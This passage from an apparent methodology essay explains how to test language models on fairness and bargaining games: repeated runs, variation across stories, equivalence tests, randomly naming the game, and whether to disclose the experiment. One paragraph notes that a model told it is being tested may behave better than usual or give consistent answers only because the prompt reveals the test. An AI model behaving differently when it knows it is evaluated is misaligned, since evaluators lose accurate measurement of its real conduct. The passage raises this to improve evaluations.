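| Wordings × repeats | Answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 11 |
| 50 × 2 | 100 | 53 |
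| 100 × 1 | 100 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.9 is high but realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. The correlations between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The researchers set most models to give fairly predictable output, so correlations could be lower at more random settings.

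Repeats are still useful for estimating noise, which takes at least two per wording. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three for a pilot. Many repeats also make sense when the tester only wants to know about one exact prompt, such as one used in a company's product. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners' replies, likewise treats agreement between runs as evidence about only the prompt and model tested.

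The same problem arises across stories. In the invented data, unequal payoffs reduce Birch's share by 18 tokens in the server story, 16 in the irrigation story and 2 in the commission story, an average drop of 12. With only those three numbers, a 95% confidence interval for the average drop in other stories of this kind runs from about −10 to 34, so the tester can't be sure that the payoffs matter in new stories. Treating all 24 answers as independent would hide this uncertainty, because the average drop would then be more than five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). Testing more stories would reduce the uncertainty, but repeating the same three wouldn't help.

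Comparisons between models have this weakness too. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined scores that researchers calculate from a model's internal activity. The ranking of the models changed with the prompt, and in every model family, whether the score rose or fell with model size depended on the framing. Researchers could correct this by averaging over prompts, but not by adding more test items under one prompt.

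### Showing that an answer has not changed

If a model follows a stable fairness rule, changing the story shouldn't change its answer. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and a test with only three stories would miss most differences.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of stability. Before collecting data, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. The tester concludes the two sets of answers are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin.

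The margin should depend on which rules the tester wants to tell apart. In the unequal token problem, equal payoffs and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution are about 4.8 tokens apart. With a margin of 5, a switch between them would count as no change, so the tester would need a smaller margin, such as 2, to detect it.

Suppose Birch gets 1 token more in office stories than in garden stories, with a standard error of 2. The difference isn't significant, but the 90% interval, from −2.3 to 4.3, is too wide for the tester to claim equivalence. With 16 times as many stories, the standard error would fall to about 0.5. If the difference were still 1, the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.8. That excludes zero but lies inside the equivalence margin, so the difference would be statistically significant but too small to matter.

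Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to compare models with people, and published the margins about three hours before the first run. The margin was 5 percentage points for both ultimatum offers and dictator gifts. One of the 12 models matched the average human ultimatum offer of 40%, and none matched the average dictator gift of 28%. The same method would work for comparing answers across stories.

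Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of 14 personas on the consistency of models' budget choices and concluded that personas have no impact on it. They may be right, since they planned their samples to detect a difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they also corrected for 112 tests, which makes a real effect easier to miss. A confidence interval for each persona's effect would have shown how large an effect the data could rule out.

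### Naming the game at random

If a model is reciting, its answers should change when it stops recognizing the game. An obvious check is to compare runs in which the model mentions the game with runs in which it doesn't. Robinson and Burden did this for their prisoner's dilemma stories. Depending on the model, 16.5% to 70.5% of the written justifications mentioned the dilemma or game theory.

This comparison can mislead because nobody assigned recognition at random. Suppose a model recognizes the token problem in 80 of 100 sales stories and 20 of 100 garden stories. It gives Birch 40 tokens in every sales story and 34 in every garden story, whether or not it recognizes the game.

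| | Sales stories | Garden stories | Average for Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80 | 20 | 38.8 |
| Not recognized | 20 | 80 | 35.2 |

Recognition seems to add 3.6 tokens but has no effect. Comparing runs of the same story would remove this error, but not all others. For example, a model that has already settled on a selfish choice may mention game theory to justify it, in which case the choice caused the mention.

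The tester can fix this by naming the game in a random half of the prompts for each combination of story and payoffs. For the token problem, the added sentence could be "This is a bargaining problem from game theory." The other prompts should get a sentence of similar length that names no game. Apart from chance variation, the two halves then differ only in that sentence, so any reliable difference in the answers comes from it.

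If a model recites "half", naming the game should move its answers to the unequal problem from about 33 towards 50. The phrase "bargaining problem" could also prompt the model to use the Nash solution, which would move them towards 40. Either shift would show that knowledge of the literature can change the answer the model gives when the game isn't named.

A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized the game in both halves. The tester can check this by asking about recognition in separate conversations. Suppose the name raises recognition from 30% to 95% and Birch's average from 35 to 41.5 tokens. Dividing the change in tokens by the change in recognition gives 6.5 / 0.65 = 10 tokens as the effect of recognition in runs where the model recognized the game only because of the name. This assumes that the name affects answers only through recognition, which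 is doubtful because a mention of game theory may also suggest that the user wants a selfish or technical answer.

Published experiments often change the game's name and its story together. Dong and colleagues' basic ultimatum prompt has the system message "Standard ultimatum experiment", while their printed stories have titles such as "Splitting a research grant". A difference in results between the two could come from the name, the grant or the collaborator who replaces the anonymous participant.

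When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos presented the prisoner's dilemma as a neutral task with the same payoffs, Llama 3 8B's cooperation rose from 2% to 100%. They conclude that the model had defected because it recognized the game, not because it compared the payoffs. Defecting earned more in both versions, so if they are right, the model's payoff-maximizing choice in the named game was a recitation. But the neutral version changed more than the name, and the result comes from very few runs.

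### Whether to tell the model about the experiment

Changing one detail in a prompt may also change what a model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer considering one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the usual price. When they had the model fill in missing details, it gave a higher previous price, a more expensive competitor and a later expiry date if the product's current price was higher.

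These inferences make sense in ordinary life, where expensive products tend to be in expensive stores. In an experiment, they mix the effect of the price with the effects of everything else the model associates with that price. When Gui and Toubia surveyed 1,000 people, demand fell as prices rose, whereas the model's simulated demand first rose and then fell.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) presents a formal condition, due to Perkowski, for when a simulated experiment gives the right effect. If β₀ is the simulation's average error before a change and β₁ its average error after the change, then

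measured effect = true effect + (β₁ − β₀).

An error cancels out of a comparison between treatments only if it is the same in each. This problem can arise even when a tester is studying the model itself rather than trying to match human answers. When Birch's rate rises from $1 to $2 per token, a model may infer that Birch is richer or more skilled. If it then gives Birch fewer tokens, it may be equalizing payoffs or compensating Alder for being poorer.

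Stating the missing details is one remedy, but it can lead the model to focus too much on them. When Gui and Toubia told the model a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, describing people by 14 demographic details gave an average error of 0.225. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but adding more traits, up to 30 details in total, raised it to 0.193.

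Gui and Toubia mainly propose disclosing the experimental design in the prompt. They argue that a prompt with a price in it is ambiguous, because it can be read as a question about what a customer does when an experimenter sets that price or when the store happens to charge it. No model can answer both questions correctly with a single reply. Their revised prompt explains that the price is random and that the customer doesn't know this. It reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

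The revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so some of the improvement may come from asking for a prediction instead of a choice. A version that disclosed the design but kept the customer role would separate the two effects.

Cook and colleagues contrast this proposal with hiding the game, and the two do conflict. Telling a model that it is in an experiment makes it more likely to recognize the game and may make it behave better than it otherwise would. Telling it that the story varies while the payoffs stay the same would be worse, since the model could then give consistent answers just because the prompt reveals that the test is for consistency.

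Whether to disclose the design depends on the purpose of the test. Gui and Toubia want to predict what people would do, and disclosing the design brings the model's answers closer to what people do. A tester who wants to know how a model will divide money in ordinary use should usually hide the design, because real users won't describe one. If the model infers in ordinary use that a well-paid person is rich, that inference is part of the behavior being tested.

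A tester can often prevent a misleading inference without revealing the experiment, for example by saying that a lottery decided which branch pays $2 per point. A model may treat a rate set by lottery differently from an earned one, but the tester could measure the lottery's effect by including it in a random half of the stories.
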